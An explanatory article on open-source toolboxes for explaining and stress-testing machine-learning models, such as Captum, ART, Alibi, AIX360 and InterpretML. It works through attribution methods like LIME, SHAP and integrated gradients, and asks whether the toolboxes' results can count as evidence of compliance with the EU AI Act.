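# Open-source toolboxes for explaining and stress-testing machine-learning models, and whether their results count as evidence of regulatory compliance

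## The toolboxes and the idea of conformity assessment

Open-source toolboxes are free software libraries for examining trained machine-learning models. Some explain a model's predictions. Others attack the model with slightly altered inputs to find where it fails, or estimate how reliable its stated confidence is. Companies and university groups have released these libraries since 2016, mainly for other developers and researchers.

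Over the same period, governments began to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act, which started to come into force in August 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires their providers to show that the systems are accurate and robust. The toolboxes produce numbers about robustness and related properties, but whether a provider can offer those numbers to a regulator as proof depends largely on how the software calculates them.

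### Classifiers, scores and gradients

Most of the toolboxes work on classifiers, which are functions that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog", or "grant the loan" or "refuse it". The input is a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, which might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the income, age and debts of an applicant. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. After that the weights normally stay fixed.

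For each class $k$ the classifier computes a score $z_k(x)$, and it predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks usually convert the scores into figures that look like probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The results are all positive and add up to one. The largest of them is the model's confidence in its prediction.

The gradient of the score for class $k$ is a list with one entry per input. Entry $i$, written $\partial z_k / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes as input $i$ increases slightly while the other inputs stay fixed.

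PyTorch, the project that publishes the toolbox Captum, introduces it with a toy network small enough to work through by hand. The network has three inputs, three middle units and two outputs. Each middle unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), the sums are −4.2, 0.3 and 4.8, so the units pass on 0, 0.3 and 4.8. The second layer combines these values into scores of −4.4 for the first class and 10.9 for the second, so the network predicts the second class. The gradient of the second score with respect to the inputs is (3, 6, 9). Raising the third input by 0.1 should therefore raise that score by 0.9, and it does, to 11.8. The match is exact only because no middle unit switches on or off during the change. In a real network, the gradient describes only local behaviour and can mislead over larger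 steps.

An explanation method can use those three numbers to report that the score is most sensitive to the third input, and an attacker can use them to decide which input to tamper with and in which direction. This is why explanation tools and attack tools share so much machinery, and why Captum, an explanation library, also includes adversarial attacks.

Softmax turns the toy network's two scores into a confidence above 99.9999 percent, even though nobody trained the network and its weights are consecutive whole numbers typed in for the demonstration. Because softmax calculates confidence only from a model's scores, testers have to measure separately how often the model is right.

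### What a tool needs from the model

Someone who holds the model's weights can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the network. Someone who can only send inputs and read the answers has to estimate it, for instance by nudging one input at a time by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{z_k(x + h e_i) - z_k(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ stands for a change in input $i$ alone. The method takes one query per input plus one for the starting point. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so computing a single gradient takes 150,529 queries. More sophisticated estimates need fewer queries but are noisier. If the service returns only the name of the top class, the formula fails, because a tiny change in the input almost never changes the class. Attacks that use only the class, known as decision-based attacks, have to search for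 the boundary between classes instead.

A tool has white-box access when it can use the model's internals and black-box access when it can only query the model. Many toolboxes include methods of both kinds. Seldon, the London company that made the Alibi toolbox, labels each of the toolbox's thirteen explanation methods by the access it requires. Seven can run with only a prediction function. Three more query the model but assume that it is differentiable (has a gradient), and the remaining three need a supported model type or access to the model's internals. An outside assessor to whom a company grants only query access can therefore count on about half of the methods.

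### The toolboxes and who looks after them

The table shows the toolboxes' status as recorded during 2026. "Unconfirmed" means current records don't confirm which release is the latest, and "at launch" means the licence may have changed since launch.

| Toolbox | Maker | First release | What it measures | Access needed | Licence | Maintainer or host | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
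| CleverHans | Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and others | 2016 | Adversarial robustness | Mostly gradients | MIT | CleverHans Lab, University of Toronto | 4.0.0, July 2021 |
| Foolbox | University of Tübingen | 2017 | Adversarial robustness | Gradients or queries, by attack | MIT | Bethge Lab, Tübingen | 3.3.4, March 2024 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | IBM | 2018 | Resistance to four kinds of attack | Gradients or queries, by attack | MIT | Linux Foundation's AI arm | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
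| InterpretML | Microsoft | 2019 | Explanations; also supplies readable models | Queries, or a model trained with the toolbox | MIT at launch | Microsoft | Unconfirmed |
| Alibi | Seldon | 2019 | Explanations | Varies by method | Business Source License since January 2024; Apache 2.0 before | Unsettled since Seldon's sale | 0.9.6, April 2024 |
| AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) | IBM | 2019 | Explanations | Varies by method | Apache 2.0 at launch | Linux Foundation's AI arm | Unconfirmed |
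| Captum | Facebook, now Meta | 2019 | Feature attribution | Mostly gradients | BSD | PyTorch project | 0.9.0, April 2026 |
| Uncertainty Quantification 360 (UQ360) | IBM | 2021 | Uncertainty of predictions | Varies by method | Apache 2.0 at launch | IBM | Unconfirmed |
| Responsible AI Toolbox | Microsoft | 2021 | Errors, explanations, fairness | Mostly queries | MIT at launch | Microsoft | Unconfirmed |
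| Responsible AI Toolbox | MIT Lincoln Laboratory | 2022 | Robustness | Gradients | MIT at launch | MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Unconfirmed |

The wiki *Tools* divides InterpretML into glass-box models, which are simple enough in form that a person can read their parts as the explanation, and post-hoc methods for models that nobody can read that way. ART covers more types of attack than the other attack libraries. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists evasion (altering the input), poisoning (tampering with the training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (recovering private facts about the training data). *Uncertainty Quantification 360* (Ghosh, Liao and colleagues, 2021) introduced UQ360, which focuses on uncertainty rather than attacks.

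The last column matters to anyone who wants to base a legal claim on one of these libraries, and its entries vary. Captum is clearly still maintained, with new versions in March 2025 and April 2026 listed in *captum* on the package index piwheels. ART's releases have slowed. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counts 67 releases, an average of about one every five weeks, but in June 2026 the newest was still version 1.20.1, which Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* dates to July 2025. Some work continued after that release, as OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* records a code change in December 2025.

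CleverHans and Foolbox look dormant. Snyk's *cleverhans* dates the last CleverHans release to 24 July 2021, and according to Ecosyste.ms, its code had not changed for almost two years by April 2026. PyUp dates the last Foolbox release, version 3.3.4, to 4 March 2024, and PyPI's *Foolbox* gives the same version. Ecosyste.ms still listed 3.3.4 as the latest release in June 2026, but people keep using Foolbox, with 13,827 downloads counted there in a single month.

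A library that is no longer updated will still repeat an old measurement in the old way, but the software around it keeps changing. Foolbox's maintainers list PyTorch 1.10.1 as the version they test against, while the current Captum requires PyTorch 2.3 or later. Foolbox may well run on newer versions, and its maintainers expect it to, but a team that wants both tools in one setup has to run Foolbox on a version they don't list as tested. A dormant attack library also doesn't add stronger attacks as researchers invent them, so a model can pass its tests and still be vulnerable to a method published last year.

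It is harder to tell whether anyone at IBM still works on UQ360. On its package page, IBM instructs users to copy the code from an internal server that outsiders cannot reach, though it also gives an ordinary installation command. The page seems somewhat neglected, but the toolbox may still be in development.

Alibi has changed the most. Seldon (2024) announced on 22 January that all future releases would move from the permissive Apache 2.0 licence to the Business Source License. Testing and other pre-production use remain free, but production use requires a paid licence. Earlier releases stay under Apache 2.0. As SPDX's *Business Source License 1.1* sets out, each licensor names a date on which the software passes to an open-source licence. Recent versions of Alibi are therefore, strictly speaking, "source-available" and no longer open source. This changes little for someone testing a model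 before launch, but a bank that wants to show its customers live explanations from Alibi 0.9.5 or later would have to pay.

It is less clear whom the bank would pay. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026) reported that TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, had bought Seldon. Bajaj (2026), who runs TrueFoundry, described the purchase more narrowly in *TrueFoundry + Seldon*, as Seldon's "business and customers". Bajaj promised those customers continued support for the models they already operate but did not mention Alibi. The toolbox's last release was version 0.9.6, in April 2024 (Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of alibi*).

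### Two projects with one name

Two unrelated projects are called the Responsible AI Toolbox. Microsoft's is a suite of dashboards. A developer loads a model and data, then clicks through charts of where the model errs, which features drive its predictions and how it treats different groups of people. The other comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the US Department of Defense. It is a PyTorch library that researchers use to alter inputs systematically and to train or test models on the altered inputs. Microsoft released its suite under the MIT licence, so "MIT" can appear alongside either toolbox.

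The difference matters when reading the literature on certification. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, lists "MIT's Responsible AI Toolbox" with ART and UQ360 among the tools for testing reliability, robustness and safety. The name refers to the Lincoln Laboratory library. Microsoft's dashboards, which a reader could mistake for it, don't include adversarial attacks.

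### Conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider, or an outside body, shows that a product meets the legal requirements for it. For example, under EU law, a baby's rattle, like any toy for children under three, must not have parts a child could swallow or inhale. The law doesn't specify a size, but a European standard describes a test: a loose part fails if it fits entirely inside a cylinder about as wide as a small child's throat. The manufacturer carries out this test and the others in the standard, keeps the results on file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the rattle. This is a harmonised standard, which means that a European standards body wrote it at the Commission's request to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference, a manufacturer who follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means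 the authorities must assume that the toy meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows that it doesn't. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but an approved outside body must then examine the toy.

The cylinder makes this work by tying a vague legal demand to one measurement, with a fixed instrument and a fixed criterion for failure. The toolboxes offer many instruments and the AI Act makes many demands, but such links between them are mostly missing. Forster and colleagues note that regulations and technical standards give no clear instructions on which methods and metrics to use in assessing an AI system. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap between guidelines for trustworthy AI, which cover the whole system but offer no way to quantify its trustworthiness, and technical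 tools, which quantify one aspect at a time.

The toolboxes' makers did not set out to fill that gap. PyTorch lists Captum's main users as model developers and interpretability researchers, followed by engineers who run models in production, and does not mention assessors. Forster and colleagues, who are developing a certification scheme with the certification company CertX, conclude that the toolboxes were developed in parallel with one another and largely "disconnected from the regulatory and certification frameworks", and that it is therefore unclear how suitable they are for assessing compliance.

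## Explanations: what Captum, Alibi, AIX360 and InterpretML compute

Captum, Alibi, AIX360 and InterpretML all produce explanations, but of several different kinds. When a bank uses a model to score loan applications, a rejected applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, a loan officer wants to compare the case with similar past cases, and a developer wants to see which inputs raised or lowered the score. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced AIX360, uses a bank of this sort as an example and argues that no single method suits everyone involved.

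| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | Who might ask | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-box model | How does the model treat this feature in general? | An executive or reviewer | InterpretML, AIX360 |
| Feature attribution | How much did each input add to this score, compared with some reference? | A developer | Captum, Alibi, InterpretML |
| Rule or counterfactual | What would keep this decision the same, or change it? | The applicant | Alibi, AIX360 |
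| Prototype | Which known cases resemble this one? | The loan officer | AIX360 |

### Models that people can read directly

The most direct way to explain a model is to build one that people can read. InterpretML offers several such glass-box models, and its own addition is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, define it by the formula

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

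Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a function of one feature. The link function $g$ converts $E[y]$ to a scale on which these terms can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, $E[y]$ is a probability $p$, and $g(p)$ is usually the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Suppose the constant is −1.0, and an applicant's income contributes +1.1, her debts −0.3 and her age +0.4. The total is 0.2, which corresponds to a 55 percent chance of repayment. Nothing else goes into the prediction, so those four numbers explain it completely.

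Training starts with every $f_j$ at zero. The software fits a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no splits) to the model's current errors, using only the first feature. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to $f_1$, recalculates the errors and moves on to the second feature, cycling through all the features many times. Because each step is tiny, the order of the features hardly matters. Cycling also reduces the problems caused by overlapping features, such as salary and total income, because neither feature's curve can absorb their whole shared effect before the other is updated. At the end, the software adds up each feature's trees to form one curve, which it stores as a lookup table. A reviewer can plot the curve for age and see, for instance, that the score climbs steeply between 20 and 50.

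Some effects depend on two features together. For example, a large loan may be risky only for someone with a low income. The EBM can detect such pairs and add a term $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for each, which a reader can still view as a two-dimensional chart.

There is decent evidence that the EBM, though readable, can match the accuracy of other methods on tabular data. Nori and colleagues compared it with four other methods on five datasets, using default settings throughout. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The EBM came first or joint first on four datasets. On the fifth, credit-card fraud, it scored 0.975, behind XGBoost (0.981), a popular method that combines many trees, and logistic regression (0.979). However, the EBM's developers ran the comparison themselves, and the heart-disease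 dataset had only 303 rows. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still describes the method as about as accurate as XGBoost.

The main drawback is that a bank has to replace its existing model to get the benefit. The approach also suits tables much better than photographs, where a single pixel means little by itself.

### LIME's local linear fit

A bank that keeps its neural network needs a post-hoc method. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is among the best known, and both InterpretML and Captum include it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. For a text classifier, LIME works like this:

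1. Represent the text as a list of the words it contains.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with some words removed at random.
3. Query the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a linear model, with a limited number of words, to the weighted answers.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises

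$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $f$ is the model under study, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the list of words it retains. $D$ measures the distance from the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega$ enforces the limit on the number of words. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

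Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94 percent of the held-out posts correctly. LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that the held-out posts shared, so the accuracy score could not reveal it.

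LIME only needs to query the model, but it relies on choices with no obviously right answer, especially the width $\sigma$ and how it removes parts of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches can't expose that rule, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will be faithful either. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, objected that such local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when the model has only one variable.

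### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number, called an attribution, for each feature. They asked which way of choosing the attributions has three properties. Local accuracy means that the constant and the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same, regardless of the other features.

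Only one solution has all three, and it comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. Applied to a model, the features are the players, and the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ runs over every group of features that leaves out $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ also becomes known, and the fraction in front weights each change so that the sum is an average over all possible orders of learning the features. Lundberg and Lee call the results SHAP values.

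Shapley's own justification used four axioms, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states in modern form. The attributions sum to the total (efficiency). Interchangeable features get equal attributions (symmetry), and a feature that never changes the value gets zero (dummy). If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity).

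Suppose the bank's model uses only two facts about an applicant, her income (A) and her debts (B), and gives her a score of 0.9. With neither fact known, the expected output is 0.2, the average score over the bank's past applicants. It is 0.5 with only her income known and 0.3 with only her debts known. There are two possible orders. If income comes first, it raises the expected output from 0.2 to 0.5, and if it comes second, from 0.3 to 0.9. The Shapley value is the average of the two steps:

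$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(0.5-0.2)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.3) = 0.45$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac12(0.3-0.2)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.5) = 0.25$$

Together they make 0.7, which is the gap between her score and the average.

With two features there are four groups to evaluate. With twenty there are more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about that number. The toolboxes therefore estimate. Kernel SHAP, which Alibi and Captum both offer, reuses LIME's regression but replaces its improvised weights with

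$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $|z'|$ is the number left in place. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 0.25, and a copy that keeps two gets 0.125. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights over all possible copies yields the exact Shapley values. In practice the software samples some of the copies, so two runs can differ slightly. For models made of decision trees, a variant called Tree SHAP calculates the values exactly and quickly.

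### The same prediction against a different baseline

The 0.2 in the example is the average score of the bank's past applicants. Suppose an analyst instead compares the applicant with the bank's existing borrowers, who score 0.6 on average. The model is the same, and the applicant still scores 0.9. The expected output with only her income known happens to stay at 0.5, but the expected output with neither fact known rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the expected output with only her debts known also rises.

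| Known about the applicant | Compared with past applicants | Compared with existing borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Income only (A) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Debts only (B) | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attribution to income | 0.45 | −0.075 |
| Attribution to debts | 0.25 | 0.375 |

An attribution is always relative to a baseline, the input or dataset that stands in for "nothing known", and the user picks it. For example, a loan applicant's income may be the main reason for her high score when the baseline is other applicants, but count slightly against her when the baseline is people who already have loans. Both calculations are correct, because her income is high for the first group and a little low for the second. *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that in practice the reference value is typically either an average output or the output for a chosen input, such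 as an empty string for a text classifier.

After choosing the comparison data, the analyst still has to choose how the software fills in unknown features. To calculate the expected output when only the applicant's age is known, the software can draw her other features from any row of the data, which can produce impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Or it can draw them only from people of her age, which is more realistic but harder to estimate. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent. Tree SHAP supports both, so two analysts can use the same tool on the same model and data and still get different numbers.

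Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions along with the result. A checklist like this seems necessary if attributions are to serve as evidence. The comparison data for a Shapley value must be specified, just as the toy-safety standard fixes the size of the cylinder used to test for small parts. A company that is free to choose the data can influence which features appear to matter. In the example above, it could make income look harmless without changing the model.

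### Integrated gradients

Shapley methods need many queries, but someone who has the model's weights can use gradients instead, which are Captum's speciality. Reading off the gradient at the input, as in the toy network of the previous section, can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so this method gives $x$ no credit for the output of 1, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

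Their solution, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ marks the position along the line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 points were enough.

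The method satisfies several axioms:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their internals differ.
- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- **Symmetry:** two features that play identical roles, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.

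Completeness is the most important axiom for interpreting the results. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". It also makes them depend on the baseline, as Captum's toy network shows. The network's second score is 10.9 for the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) and 1 for a baseline of (0, 0, 0). The gradient is (3, 6, 9) along the whole line between them, so the attributions are 1.5, 1.2 and 7.2, which add up to 9.9, the difference between the scores. A baseline of (1, 1, 1) has a score of 19 and gives the same gradient along the line, but the attributions are −1.5, −4.8 and −1.8. Every sign has flipped, and the second input now has the largest attribution in magnitude instead of the third.

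For images, those two baselines would be a black picture and a white one. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, list both as common choices, along with the average of the two, and warn users to choose carefully. One reason is that the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline a black pixel always gets zero, even if the model recognises the object by its dark parts.

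Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give $x_1$ all the credit because it is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally because raising either number alone from the baseline leaves the minimum at 0. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own set of axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

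### Anchors

Readers can't tell from an attribution how far it applies. LIME might give the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader could reasonably conclude that "not" helps a review, although it does the opposite in "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the weights with if-then rules. An anchor is a set of conditions that is enough to keep the prediction the same, almost regardless of the other features. In this example, "not" and "bad" together are an anchor for a positive review.

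Each anchor comes with two figures. Take altered versions $z$ of the input $x$ and let $A(z) = 1$ when the rule's conditions hold. Then

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z) = 1\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\bigl(A(z) = 1\bigr)$$

*Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Alibi, shows the rule the toolbox produces for a flower classifier, which is that the petals are more than 1.80 cm wide and the sepals at most 2.80 cm wide. When both conditions hold, the model gives the same answer about 98 percent of the time (the rule's precision). They hold for about 32 percent of cases (its coverage).

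The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. In the settings Ribeiro and colleagues used, the software keeps the ten most precise candidates at each stage and uses most of its queries on those whose precision is still hard to distinguish. It accepts a rule when there is enough statistical confidence that the rule's precision reaches a threshold, normally 95 percent. It returns the accepted rule with the widest coverage.

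One anchor for a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested required the person to be male, black and unmarried, with one to five earlier offences and a crime not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions.

Precise anchors often apply to few cases. In simulations on three datasets with three kinds of model, anchors were right for 93 to 99.7 percent of the new cases they applied to, but they applied to between 1 and 29 percent of cases. Near a decision boundary, they become almost useless. One prediction, made with 57 percent confidence, needed an anchor with nine conditions, including the person's country, race, sex and occupation, so few other people would match it.

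In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 26 students predicted what a model would do on new cases and could answer "I don't know". On an income dataset, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they made a prediction, while those who had seen one LIME explanation were right 68 percent of the time. However, the anchor group made predictions for only 43 percent of the questions, compared with 89 percent for the LIME group. On the rearrest data, the two groups were equally accurate after one explanation. The study was small and its participants had all studied machine learning, so it is weak evidence of how loan applicants would perform.

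The precision figure also depends on how the software alters the input. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features in the rule and replace the others with values from another row. For photographs, they paste in parts of unrelated pictures. A precision of 98 percent on these composites doesn't guarantee the same precision on the photographs the model will process in use.

### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

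The rejected applicant probably has little use for any of this. Wachter and colleagues proposed giving people like her a counterfactual explanation, which states that the result would have been different if certain facts had been different, such as "You would have got the loan with an income of €45,000." She can use this explanation without understanding the model.

To find one, the software keeps the model fixed and searches for an input $x'$ that produces the desired output $y'$ while staying close to the original $x$:

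$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

It solves this repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time to increase the penalty for missing the target, until the output is close enough to $y'$. The median absolute deviation, $\text{MAD}_k$, is the typical distance of feature $k$ from its median. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a common scale. If incomes typically deviate by €10,000 and debts by €2,000, a raise of €5,000 counts as 0.5 and paying off €3,000 of debt counts as 1.5, so the search will favour the raise. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to produce answers that change only a few features.

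The nearest counterfactual may require a change the applicant can't make, such as becoming five years younger. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several different counterfactuals, which the search can find if it starts from different random points. They also note that, in discrimination cases, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show the opposite, because each counterfactual reveals only some of what the decision depends on. In their test on law-school data, the counterfactuals for a biased model changed the race of black students but not of white students.

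Counterfactual explanations are closely related to attacks on models. An adversarial example is also a nearby input that gets a different answer, and Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest such change as a counterfactual under another name. The two differ mainly in how they measure distance, since most attacks change many features imperceptibly, while a useful explanation changes a few by amounts a person can act on. Alibi also has a variant that steers the search towards typical examples of the new class, so the result looks more like real data.

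AIX360 and Alibi both include a more elaborate version, the contrastive explanations method. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrowed the idea from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum rules out pneumonia, so the patient probably has flu. The method finds a pertinent positive, the smallest part of the input that is enough for the same classification, and a pertinent negative, the smallest addition that would change it. In a picture of a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal stroke at the top that would have turned it into a 5.

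To find the pertinent negative, the software looks for an addition $\delta$ to the input $x_0$ that minimises

$$c\,L(x_0 + \delta) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert x_0 + \delta - \text{AE}(x_0 + \delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term, $L$, falls as another class overtakes the original one. The middle two terms keep the addition small and confined to few features. The last term is optional and uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to reproduce normal data. It reproduces unusual inputs poorly, so this term penalises unrealistic results.

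*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative amounts to finding a counterfactual. This seems right, except that Dhurandhar and colleagues allow only additions. That restriction again requires a baseline, a value that represents a feature's absence. For a white digit on a black background, that value is a black pixel. For an applicant's age, it is hard to say what the value would be, so the user has to choose one.

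### Prototypes and rules in AIX360

A loan officer may trust a comparison with real people more than any set of weights. AIX360's ProtoDash method picks out a few cases from the data that resemble the applicant, or that together represent a whole dataset, and gives each a weight. To show where the resemblance lies, AIX360 also rates the similarity of each feature $j$ as

$$\theta_j = e^{-|x_j - x'_j| / \sigma_j}$$

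where $x'$ is the prototype and $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation. Identical values score 1, and values one standard deviation apart score about 0.37. The officer can then see that an approved customer had nearly the same income as the applicant but a much longer credit history. Prototypes show which cases are alike in the data. They don't prove that the model reached its decision because of the likeness.

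Another AIX360 method, TED, requires training data that includes a reason for each decision, and the model learns to predict both the decision and the reason. Real datasets rarely include reasons, so Arya and colleagues demonstrated TED on an invented dataset of 10,000 employees, with 25 rules for who is likely to resign. The explanations use familiar language, such as "not being paid competitively". But the model learns to predict the reason an expert would give, which may not reflect how the model produced the decision.

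For an executive who wants to understand the whole model, AIX360 can learn a short rule instead. Its Boolean rule method produces statements such as "approve if the credit score is high and there are no late payments, or if the loan is small and the income is stable". The software minimizes errors plus a penalty for every clause and condition, so it prefers a longer rule only if the reduction in errors outweighs the added penalty. There are too many possible clauses to check them all, so the software starts with a handful, searches for a clause that would improve the result, adds it and repeats until it finds no more.

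The original algorithm relied on a type of solver that is often expensive. Arya and colleagues replaced it with a quicker search that is easier to install but can't guarantee that no better clause exists. A related method gives each rule a weight and sums the weighted rules. Its single-condition rules form curves much like an EBM's, and AIX360 can plot them. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that a model with tens of rules takes real effort to read.

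If the bank trains a rule on past repayments and uses it to make decisions, the rule is a glass-box model and is itself an exact explanation of those decisions. A rule trained to imitate the neural network that makes the decisions is only an approximation of that network. The two kinds of rule can look the same when written down, so an auditor would need to ask which kind the bank has provided.

### What the makers had in mind

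The four toolboxes had different aims, according to the papers that introduced them. Nori and colleagues built InterpretML to make explanation methods easy to compare, so it puts them behind one interface with shared charts. Kokhlikyan and colleagues built Captum because existing libraries did not support PyTorch well. They wanted it to handle images, text, audio and video, and to attribute a prediction to units inside the network as well as to its inputs. With Alibi, Klaise and colleagues aimed to turn research code into software that companies could run in production. Arya and colleagues intended AIX360 to close the gap between the explanations society needs and those researchers were producing.

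Three of the four papers mention regulators or regulatory compliance. Nori and colleagues list compliance among the uses of interpretability, and Klaise and colleagues mention regulators who audit models. Arya and colleagues say that a regulator will want to understand the system as a whole to make sure it complies with the law, but their example of which AIX360 method suits whom covers a loan officer, an applicant and a bank executive, not a regulator.

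Alibi comes closest to being useful to an auditor because it attaches a record of the settings to every explanation. Klaise and colleagues call this record an audit trail. In the flower example, it includes the 95 percent threshold and shows that nobody had fixed the random seed, so a second run might give a different rule. It doesn't identify the training data from which the software drew its altered inputs, so an auditor who wanted to repeat the calculation would have to ask for that separately.

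### Language models

All four toolboxes predate the chatbot boom, and their founding papers deal mainly with models that output a class or a number. A language model outputs text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its input may be a long prompt. Captum appears to have adapted furthest to language models. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, December 2023) presents version 0.7, which attributes a chosen output to parts of the prompt by measuring changes in the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that output.

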